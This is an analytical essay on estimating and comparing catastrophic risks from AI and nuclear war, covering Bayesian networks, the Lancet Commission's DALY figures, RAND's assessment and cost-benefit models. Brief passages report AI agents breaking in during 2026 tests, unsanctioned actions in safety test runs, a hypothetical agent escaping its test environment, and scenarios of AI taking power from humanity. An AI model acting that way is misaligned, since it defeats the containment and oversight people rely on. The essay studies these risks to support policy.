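Here is a much smaller network with invented figures. A regulator requires a pause if the chance of a billion-dollar attack within a year exceeds 1%.

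| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI | 5% | 1% |
| Less capable AI | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI system is highly capable and an independent 30% chance that defences are weak. Weighting the four cells by these probabilities gives a risk of 0.8%, so the system may stay in use. If new tests then show that the system is highly capable, the risk rises to 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%, and the developer has to pause. Better defences that cut the chance of weakness to 10% would lower the risk only to 1.4%, so this measure alone would not end the pause.

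Larger networks quickly become difficult because experts would have to supply most of the probabilities. A variable that depends on ten others, each with two possible states, needs 1,024 of them. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, so it can't show attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

A less technical problem with every threshold of this kind is that the risk estimate may be only a lower bound. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues based on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that this may be true of many current methods, because they cover a small part of all possible scenarios. A lower bound above the threshold is a good reason to stop. If it is below the threshold, the true risk could still be on either side, so companies can't use it to show that a system is safe enough, though they will want to.

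### Questions the workshop left open

Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling such links is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. Where data are scarce, the extra detail may only make a model look accurate, so some participants preferred simpler models.

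The participants also expected to need several models. Two models could give very different estimates of yearly damage but rank two safety measures in the same order, which may be enough for someone choosing between them. A shared ranking is less reassuring if both models depend on the same benchmarks or the same few experts. It also doesn't help much with thresholds, where the decision depends on the size of the risk.

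The hardest question was how to check a model of an event that has never happened. Researchers can test parts of such a model, for example by using a controlled experiment with and without AI, like those SaferAI has in mind, to replace or correct one input. Jackson and colleagues also want modellers to record every assumption with its evidence, and to revise the model when a much more capable system appears or an assumption fails, rather than only at fixed dates. These steps would not validate the overall estimate, but they would make out-of-date figures easier to find.

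Participants disagreed less about who should do the work. Several thought that developers should produce the basic models and that outside evaluators should challenge them with independent information. The same organisation should not advise a developer and later audit it. For an overall assessment, some suggested a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independent models. They also warned that governments had pressured that panel to be cautious and that AI companies would have similar reasons to want low estimates.

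### Can the 2026 incidents serve as near misses?

According to the workshop paper, few possible near misses for an AI catastrophe are well documented. The most obvious candidates are the 2026 break-ins by AI agents that were being tested. Unlike a benchmark score, they show a failure of control outside the test environment.

If hundreds of copies of one model take part in a break-in, an analyst could count one incident or hundreds. Historians of the Cuban missile crisis have a similar counting problem, but copies of a model share the same flaws, so counting one incident better reflects the amount of independent evidence.

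Estimating a rate also requires the number of times that nothing went wrong. Incident reports rarely include this number, but tests can provide it. The UK's AI Security Institute saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%) with safeguards off. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%. This is a useful measure of what the systems tend to do without safeguards, but it isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and the tasks are different.

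For a catastrophe to follow from the events such a figure measures, the safeguards have to fail, people have to miss the problem or be unable to stop it, and the harm has to spread worldwide. As with the nuclear false alarms, people can cite these incidents as evidence of danger because of how far they went, or of safety because they ended. There is now some data on the first step toward a catastrophe, but none on the last ones.

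The incidents are much stronger evidence about model error. As an invented example, suppose a developer's analysis put the chance of an agent escaping its test environment at one in 1,000 a year. The developer allowed a 5% chance that this analysis was wrong, in which case the chance of an escape was 50%. After a single escape, Bayes' theorem raises the chance that the analysis was wrong from 5% to 96%, because an escape was so unlikely if the analysis was right. The developer's other safety analyses then deserve less trust too, especially if they rest on the same assumptions about containment.

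Better records would require companies to report their own failures. Workshop participants proposed legal protection for those who do so in good faith, and a neutral body to collect the reports. They cited NASA's aviation reporting system, which began because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. New York's RAISE Act includes a duty to report critical safety incidents. Incident counts alone won't give a rate, though. The reports would also have to include how many comparable runs had no incident, which safeguards were on, and what finally stopped the agent.

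## Comparing AI and nuclear war with other threats: the Lancet Commission of 2026

A government with limited money needs a common unit to compare AI and nuclear war with each other and with ordinary dangers such as smoking. In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 people convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*, compared 17 threats in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A death 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and ten years with an illness that takes away a fifth of a person's health count as two.

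### How a threat gets on the list

The Commission defined a threat as one of the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026) reports that Natalia Kanem, the Commission's co-chair, called this definition "deliberately inclusive" and said it was why obesity appears on the same list as nuclear war. NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act* reports that the Commission considered hundreds of candidates.

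The Commission measured each threat in "amenable" DALYs, which World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* defines as the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst future over the years 2025 to 2100. For climate change, the difference between a future with about 1.8 °C of warming and one with 4.4 °C is 1.89 billion DALYs. The figure excludes harm that would happen even at 1.8 °C, so it measures how much policy could achieve rather than how much damage climate change will do.

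The Commission put nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI in a separate category because they could cause human extinction by 2100. The other 15 threats each have at least a billion amenable DALYs, equivalent to about two COVID-19 pandemics. Eight are habits or health problems: obesity, smoking, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, poor mental health, unhealthy ageing, childhood malnutrition and drug-resistant infections. The other seven are natural pandemics, air pollution, climate change, conventional war, income inequality, poor education and the collapse of international health aid.

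| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity, including poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |
| Sharp cuts in international health aid | up to 1.5 billion |

The obesity figure comes from Dockrill's *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (2026). The AI figure comes from CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, and the last two figures come from *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026). Kanem said that all 17 threats, including nuclear conflict, amount to billions of DALYs.

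A threat's rank in such a table depends partly on how broadly one defines it. Obesity, which here includes poor diet and inactivity, ranks first, but it would rank lower if the Commission had listed these separately. The figures also overlap. Obesity raises blood pressure, for example, so one death can count under both headings. Dockrill therefore warns against adding the figures together.

The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it thought they were very unlikely to cause extinction this century. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, because nobody has made any and it is too early to estimate the harm. That reason would also exclude much of the AI threat, because the Commission's account of malicious AI, as quoted by Common Dreams, includes loss of control to "agentic, unaligned artificial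 general intelligence", which nobody has made either. One difference is that forecasters had already given a probability for AI.

### Probabilities older than the Commission

Anderson reports that the Commission had no past cases to model, so it relied on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's median superforecaster gave a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. CNN reports that the Commission acknowledges a "wide divergence" among forecasters.

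The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and two months before the *Lancet* announced the Commission. IHME (2022), the health research institute that the other co-chair directs, did not include AI among the threats it said the Commission would examine. The Commission later added AI, but the probabilities it used are from before it began work.

The four years since the tournament matter more for AI than for most threats. Language models have improved faster than the participants expected, and some who gave a low risk might now give a higher one. Surveying forecasters again would address this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI catastrophe in a 2026 wave, though this may have come too late for the Commission.

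Anderson mentions some newer opinions, including that of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. One person's view can't replace a panel's estimate, but his figure is more than three times the specialists' figure for the whole century.

The tournament's question also doesn't quite match the Commission's category. The question covered extinction caused by AI, whether or not anyone intended it, and "malicious use" sounds narrower than that. But the category includes loss of control, so the match is closer than the name suggests. The Commission's list includes only naturally occurring pandemics, so a disease that terrorists engineer without AI has no obvious place in it.

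### How the choice of panel decides the rank

If, for illustration, extinction deprived 8 billion people of 40 healthy years each, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. The specialists' 3% chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 9.6 billion DALYs, about five times that from climate change. The superforecasters' 0.4% would mean 1.3 billion, less than the loss from either climate change or cuts to health aid, though doubling their estimate would put AI above both. To overtake obesity, the chance of extinction would have to exceed 7.2%, which Hubinger's estimate does.

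The specialists' 3% gives nearly the same result as the Commission's 10.4 billion. This suggests that the Commission's figure reflects the specialists' view more than the superforecasters', although other assumptions, such as ones about disasters that kill only part of humanity, could produce a similar total.

Counting catastrophes short of extinction can change whether AI or nuclear war ranks higher. The next table uses the tournament's unrounded medians and the same 40 years per death. The two columns on the right include these catastrophes as well as extinction, with an invented toll of 2 billion deaths for each catastrophe.

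| Billion DALYs | Extinction only: superforecasters | Extinction only: specialists | All catastrophes: superforecasters | All catastrophes: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.2 | 9.6 | 2.6 | 16.8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.7 |

If only extinction counts, AI ranks first for both groups. If smaller catastrophes count too, AI still ranks first on the specialists' figures, but nuclear war ranks first on the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' ranking depends on the invented death toll for a typical catastrophe. If that toll is below about 1.1 billion, AI ranks first on their figures too. Estimates of deaths from famine after a nuclear war fall on both sides of that number.

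These sums are too high because they treat the whole risk as amenable. A 3% risk counts in full only if the best plausible future has no risk. If policy could halve that risk, the amenable loss would be 4.8 billion DALYs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study of nuclear risk, the median expert thought that six policies together would cut the risk by half, so a figure based on the full probability would be twice what those policies could save.

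The AI and obesity figures may also treat probability differently. Since 10.4 billion is only about 3% of the loss from extinction in this illustration, the Commission's AI figure must already account for the chance that the disaster never happens. The obesity figure, as Dockrill describes it, is the whole gap between the best and worst cases. If that worst case is unlikely, 23.1 billion overstates obesity relative to AI. CNN also points out that the data behind the two figures differ greatly in quality. Doctors have long records of what excess weight does to health, while no malicious use of AI has yet caused harm on a global scale.

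According to an editorial in the *Lancet*, the Commission aims to prompt action rather than to rank threats. The evidence supports that more modest use. In the illustration, AI exceeds a billion DALYs on both panels' figures, though only just on the superforecasters'. That is a reason to pay attention to AI, but not a good reason to spend more on it than on climate change or less than on obesity.

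### What happens after 2100

IHME announced that the Commission would study threats over the rest of the century. This cut-off does little to distort the comparison for most of the 17 threats, because governments after 2100 can still reduce smoking or air pollution. It distorts the comparison more for threats that could cause extinction, which no later government could undo.

The 320 billion DALYs in the illustration cover only people alive when the disaster happens. At a constant population of 8 billion, people would have lived another 800 billion years in each century after it. Counting one such century at full value adds 24 billion DALYs to the specialists' figure and 3.2 billion to the superforecasters'. The specialists' total is then about 34 billion, well above the figure for obesity, and the superforecasters' is 4.5 billion, well above the figure for climate change. If ten centuries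 are counted, even the superforecasters' total far exceeds the figure for obesity. AI's rank therefore depends on the choice of panel partly because the illustration leaves out future generations.

Whether to count people who may never be born is a moral question, and setting a cut-off date does not avoid it. DALYs measure healthy years lost by people who exist, so a future with fewer people has fewer DALYs. Dockrill reports that better education ranks high on the Commission's list partly because it would slow population growth. Counting only people who exist makes sense for planning hospitals but gives absurd results for extinction. The Commission's baseline forecast is 246 billion DALYs from disease and injury between 2025 and 2100, or a little over 3 billion a year. If humanity died out in 2050, a mechanical count would record about 160 billion DALYs of illness avoided, and nothing in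 the definition of a DALY rules out treating this as a benefit, though no sensible analyst would do so.

DALYs also miss some existential catastrophes altogether. In Carlsmith's scenario, AI systems permanently take power from humanity. If they kept everybody healthy, the takeover would add no DALYs.

### RAND's assessment without a ranking

The American government had already commissioned a comparison that does not measure every threat in a single unit. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the homeland security secretary and the head of the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. RAND carried out the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes.

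| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Worst consequences | makes other catastrophes worse, destabilises society, may disempower humanity | hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones, possible extinction |
| Likelihood | "deeply uncertain" | published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% |
| Evidence | little data and little rigorous modelling | good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
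| Next ten years | risk seems to be rising, by an unknown amount | risk seems to be rising |

The assessment gives no probability of its own for either threat. The top of the nuclear range, 80% in a century, corresponds to a constant rate of 1.6% a year, which is no higher than the average from Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model.

Willis and colleagues do give numbers for natural hazards that have a record of past events. An asteroid large enough for global devastation hits about once in 10 million years, and a supereruption occurs about once in 15,000. These figures can be used to check the Commission's decision to leave both out. Over 75 years, the chance of such an asteroid is about 7.5 in a million. Even if it killed everyone, the expected loss in the earlier illustration would be 2.4 million DALYs, hundreds of times below the one-billion threshold. A supereruption has a 0.5% chance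 over the same period, which is higher than the superforecasters' estimate for extinction caused by AI. It would have to kill about 5 billion people, at 40 years lost per death, to reach the threshold. The Commission was right to leave out asteroids, but whether it was right to leave out supervolcanoes depends on how many people an eruption would kill.

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not putting a probability on every threat. First, there is too little evidence about new or poorly understood risks, and asking experts would probably not help. Second, an asteroid's orbit, a government's decision and a new technology are such different processes that ranking them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

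The Lancet Commission asks the same questions about each threat: how it could unfold, what it would do, what could stop it and how good the evidence is. The consequences it considers are deaths, damage to ecosystems, social breakdown and the loss of human capabilities, such as control over one's surroundings. A bloodless AI takeover would score zero in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) but very badly on human capabilities.

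For nuclear war, the assessment lists measures that would help after an attack, including shelters and stores of food. For AI, it lists almost no such measures, because nobody knows what the disaster would look like. The options for AI are mostly preventive: human oversight of risky decisions, monitoring of systems in use, the ability to withdraw a system, or a pause in development. An official can learn from this that delay is more harmful with AI than with nuclear war, without knowing whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%.

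Willis and colleagues also recommend judging AI by its net risk, which means weighing its benefits against its harms. This calculation is possible with the Commission's common unit, the DALY, but not with RAND's four separate categories. If AI reduced the Commission's baseline burden of disease by 5%, a figure invented for illustration, it would prevent 12.3 billion DALYs, more than the 10.4 billion the Commission attributes to malicious AI. A policy that slowed all AI equally could then do more harm than good by this measure, while one that targeted dangerous uses could keep most of the benefit.

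The case against ranking the threats is strong, but thin evidence doesn't justify waiting to plan for them. Willis and colleagues recommend developing plans for a threat when there is enough evidence to assess it. On its own, this recommendation would put AI last because people know least about it. Willis and colleagues partly correct for this by also recommending more research, as well as plans that can adapt to uncertainty no research will remove.

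They describe that uncertainty confusingly, using "aleatory" for uncertainty that research can resolve and "epistemic" for what nobody can know, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meanings. Their example of something nobody can know is the true probability of nuclear war.

### When one threat changes the other

Both assessments list AI and nuclear war separately, although AI may affect the chance of nuclear war. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could start one by reinforcing leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation or flooding decision makers with information in a crisis. People would still make the decision in each case.

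Governments have so far concentrated on keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of them. The agreement rules out letting a machine launch missiles on its own, but it doesn't address the risk that a president acts on a misleading AI-generated summary. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI tools may distort both the information leaders receive and the choices they consider.

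Others see less immediate danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say the Pentagon currently gives nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. This is only partly reassuring, because the Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence and planning in operations in Iran, and the same tools could shape a conventional crisis before anyone considers nuclear weapons.

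AI could also make nuclear war less likely. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the chance that staff fail to resolve a false alarm in time is exp(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time needed. The first row below uses their figures for an intercontinental missile, and the other rows are hypothetical.

| Effect of AI | Time available | Average time needed | Alarms unresolved in time |
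|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1% |
| Faster analysis | 16 minutes | 1.75 minutes | 0.01% |
| Faster escalation | 8 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 10% |
| Both | 8 minutes | 1.75 minutes | 1% |

Faster analysis cuts the risk a hundredfold and faster escalation raises it tenfold, but the risk stays the same if both happen. The formula also assumes that staff who resolve an alarm get the right answer, which is doubtful if the AI system has misled them.

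Not knowing whether AI will raise or lower the risk of nuclear war is a reason for concern. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that, without further information, the rapid arrival of powerful AI might be considered as likely to raise the yearly risk tenfold as to lower it tenfold. The average of those two cases is about five times the original risk, because the increase is much larger than the decrease. Over a long period the proportional increase is smaller, since a probability can't exceed 100%. If the original rate is 0.2% a year, the chance of nuclear war in 75 years is 14%. It becomes 78% if the rate rises tenfold and 1.5% if it falls tenfold, an average of about 40%. The factor of ten is a guess, so the calculation shows only that the expected risk can rise even when an increase and a decrease are equally likely.

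Separate risk totals for AI and nuclear war can count a nuclear war started by AI twice. According to Common Dreams, the Commission lists autonomous nuclear weapons among the ways people could misuse AI, and "AI deployment of nuclear weapons" among the causes of nuclear conflict. Suppose AI has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nuclear war has a 5% chance, and the only overlap is a 1% chance that AI starts a nuclear war. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 4% + 5% − 1% = 8%. Adding the two totals gives 9%, which overstates the risk by the probability of the overlap.

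Separate totals for AI and nuclear war can also obscure the connection between them. The kind of war Slovic and Lin describe would probably count as nuclear, because a person ordered the launch. Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is 8% if armed forces rely heavily on AI in crises and 3% if they don't, and that the two futures are equally likely. Keeping AI out of crisis decisions would then lower the overall chance from 5.5% to 3%. At 80 billion DALYs per catastrophe, this would save an expected 2 billion DALYs, but the whole benefit would be counted under nuclear war, even though it came from AI policy.

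An analyst can avoid both mistakes by dividing the possible disasters into groups that don't overlap and making the chance of nuclear war depend on how governments use AI. Bad relations between governments may still cause part of the gap between 8% and 3%, and restricting AI would not remove that part.

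## How much to spend: expected-loss calculations and their limits

A government that estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe must decide how much to spend on lowering it. The standard method is cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on the expected loss a measure would prevent and compares it with the measure's cost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this method to AI and found that the United States should probably spend several percent of its GDP every year to reduce the risk.

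### The price of a small risk

American agencies price safety with the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay to avoid a small risk of death, or from what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones uses that round figure. The updated version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025.

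At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person (1% × $10 million), which is more than annual American output per person, about $85,000. Jones points to COVID-19 as a precedent. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity.

### Jones's model

The model has a single risk of extinction, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of T years. Until then, everyone gives up a share s of their income each year to reduce it. The remaining risk is

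δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)].

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's main case uses a 1% risk, a ten-year period, and 50% for both φ and ξ. Spending one year's GDP would therefore reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's would reduce it to 0.625%. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, and Jones treats these figures as assumptions to vary.

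Spending should rise until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. The model also accounts for how people miss each further dollar more as their consumption shrinks.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
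| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with random inputs, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%. The best share was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in a third of runs, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is about $310 billion a year.

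### A sacrifice that lasts ten years

The main result is inconsistent with the $100,000 figure that the argument starts from. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even if the 15.8% is taken from average consumption, which is $56,000 per person, the ten-year cost is $88,000, still more than the benefit.

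The mismatch seems to come from the length of the period. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption, but his equation counts only one of the ten yearly sacrifices people make. Counting all ten is equivalent to dividing the risk by ten. On that reading, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP for a risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. It is zero for a risk of 1%, and stays there until the risk passes about 2.4%. The COVID-19 comparison has the same problem, since Americans did not give up 4% of GDP for ten years.

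In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified. That claim depends on the assumed chance of extinction in the next decade, which is worth checking before relying on it. The model can give a very large spending figure if that chance is 5% or 10%, but not if the 2022 tournament's figures are spread evenly over the years to 2100, because the AI specialists' 3% is then only about 0.4% a decade and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05%.

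### How well the first dollars work

A result of zero would also be misleading, because the model probably understates how effective early spending is. The first dollar in Jones's formula is only about 40% more effective than the average dollar in the first $31 trillion, but real programmes usually start with the cheapest and most useful measures.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures to reduce catastrophic risk, including better protective equipment and vaccines, taking American missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They estimate that the whole list would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, with at most $10 billion each for AI and nuclear weapons, and would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event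 that kills at least 5 billion people.

With a world population below 9 billion, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range at the time, that is worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today, still more than the cost. With the official central value of $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which the paper treats as more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

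The two calculations differ mostly in how much they assume spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, $400 billion would lower it by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the minimum Shulman and Thornley assume. With Jones's estimate, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would bring $29 billion of benefits. They defend their own figure by imagining many worlds that fit our evidence and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but their cautious calculation breaks even at about one in 1,600, and nobody can reliably distinguish an effect of that size from one in 1,000.

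The case for the cheap parts of the list is stronger. On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety breaks even if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. That is a good argument for spending billions on the best available measures, but little support for spending trillions.

### Does a value from small risks apply to everyone's death?

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, and the rate falls as the change gets larger. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk would not necessarily pay $1 million to avoid a one-in-ten risk, because most of them don't have $1 million. Hammitt (2020) makes this point about the pandemic in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*.

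This objection is weaker when a policy changes each person's risk only slightly, as even a policy against a huge catastrophe may do. Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-percentage-point reduction lowers an American's risk by about 5.5 in 100,000 a year, which is close to the risks that economists study. The objection is stronger against the $100,000 figure, which is for removing a 1% risk all at once.

The measurements have problems even for small risks. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, note that in many surveys the amounts people offer vary too little with the size of the risk reduction, perhaps because the reductions are too small to mean anything to them. Suppose a respondent offers $500 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of death and $600 to avoid twice that risk. The first answer implies a value of $5 million per life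 and the second $3 million.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* whether human extinction is simply the death of every individual. Someone who buys a smoke alarm expects their friends and country to carry on even if they die, and no market shows what people would pay to prevent a disaster that leaves nobody behind. The figure could well be higher. Hammitt, in *Valuing COVID-19 Mortality Risk*, thinks people plausibly place more value on avoiding risks that are dreaded, catastrophic and ambiguous. Lashkari also raises the possibility of existential catastrophes that kill no one, which these calculations leave out, as DALYs do.

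Neither calculation covers the whole world. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, about 4% of the world's population. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their cautious test if the United States paid for it alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

### The dismal theorem

These calculations all assume that the expected loss is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that it may not be, a result he called the dismal theorem.

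A heavy tail can arise even if outcomes follow a bell curve. An analyst who has to estimate the curve's width from limited data can't rule out that it is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a curve whose tail shrinks far more slowly than that of any single bell curve.

The calculation also uses the fact that an extra dollar matters more to poor people. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to 1/c², where c is consumption. If consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as now.

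The table combines the two, using invented probabilities. Each product is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, heavy tail | Product | Chance, thin tail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.125% | 12.5 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |
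| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.037% | 370 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹² |

In row n, the heavy-tailed probability is 0.01/n³ and the value of a dollar is 100ⁿ. The value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so each row adds more than the last and the sum has no limit. A society that took this literally would give up almost everything today for one more guaranteed dollar in the future. With the thin tail, the rows after the first add almost nothing.

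William Nordhaus, an economist who built some of the best-known models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of a dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A person with such preferences would pay any amount to avoid the smallest chance of total ruin, which people do not do in practice.

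Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. Limiting the worst possible loss removes it, and a limit is reasonable because the worst that can happen to the people now alive is that they all die in misery. Jones's model has such a limit, since it gives each life a finite value. But the choice of limit largely determines the answer. The heavy-tailed products in the table add up to 13.5 if the worst case is a fall to 1/100, and to about 384 if it is a fall to 1/1,000. Weitzman is therefore still right in practice that a cost-benefit result for a heavy-tailed risk depends mainly on assumptions about extremes that nobody has observed.

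### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Expected-loss calculations can also go wrong when every number is finite. Suppose one programme would certainly save 1,000 people, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion future people. The second saves 10,000 people in expectation, so the calculation favours it. Anyone who wants money for a project can claim ever larger stakes, and the calculation will eventually favour that project unless the probability falls just as fast. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed thief persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

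One answer is that the probability should usually fall, because a claim to affect a thousand times as many people needs more evidence. This works against thieves, but an analyst would still have to say how fast the probability falls. Another answer is to treat all probabilities below some cut-off as zero, but an analyst can divide most risks into smaller ones. A yearly risk of one in 1,000 is an hourly risk of about one in 9 million, so a planner who ignored everything below one in a million would ignore the danger in every hour, and therefore for the whole year.

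Most published estimates of the risk from nuclear war and AI are not tiny. People buy insurance against risks of 0.1% or 1% a year. Estimates of how much a particular grant or treaty clause would change the risk, however, involve very small numbers. The difference between one in a million and one in a billion can decide whether a grant is worth making, but no evidence distinguishes the two. The chance that the analysis is wrong is far larger than either.

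### Counting people who do not exist yet

Jones's main case and Shulman and Thornley's argument both leave out future generations. When Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population, the value of preventing extinction triples, because he counts a newborn's life as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives future people equal weight over periods as long as a million years. At a discount rate of 3%, by contrast, a benefit a century from now counts for about a nineteenth as much as the same benefit today.

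The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, challenges the largest of these multipliers in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Saving humanity this century is worth a great deal only if humanity then lasts a long time, and it won't last long if every later century is as dangerous as this one. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v and each brings a risk r of extinction. Surviving this century then brings v now, v(1 − r) from the next century, v(1 − r)² from the one after that, and so on, which adds up to v/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. The gain is

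f × r × v/r = f × v.

If the risk is the same in every century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of the value of one century, whether the risk is 1% or 50%, because the level of risk cancels out of the calculation. People who think the danger is very high and will remain so therefore can't use this calculation to argue that reducing it has astronomical value.

Defenders of the larger multipliers reply that the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. The table shows the gain from cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth, depending on the risk in every later century.

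| Risk in each later century | Gain, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 20 |

There are some reasons to expect the risk to fall. Jones mentions work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which humanity is already advanced enough to endanger itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety, so later and richer generations would be safer. Others hope that settlements on other planets will reduce the risk. But it would have to fall very far and stay low for thousands of years, and present evidence can hardly show that it will. The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of 200, and the choice between them depends on how dangerous the twenty-third century will be.

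The comparison is also incomplete because researchers have done little to compare the long-term effects of global catastrophes with those of smaller events (Baum 2019, *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*). If future people count, they also count in government decisions about schools and research, so the multiplier doesn't apply only to catastrophes.

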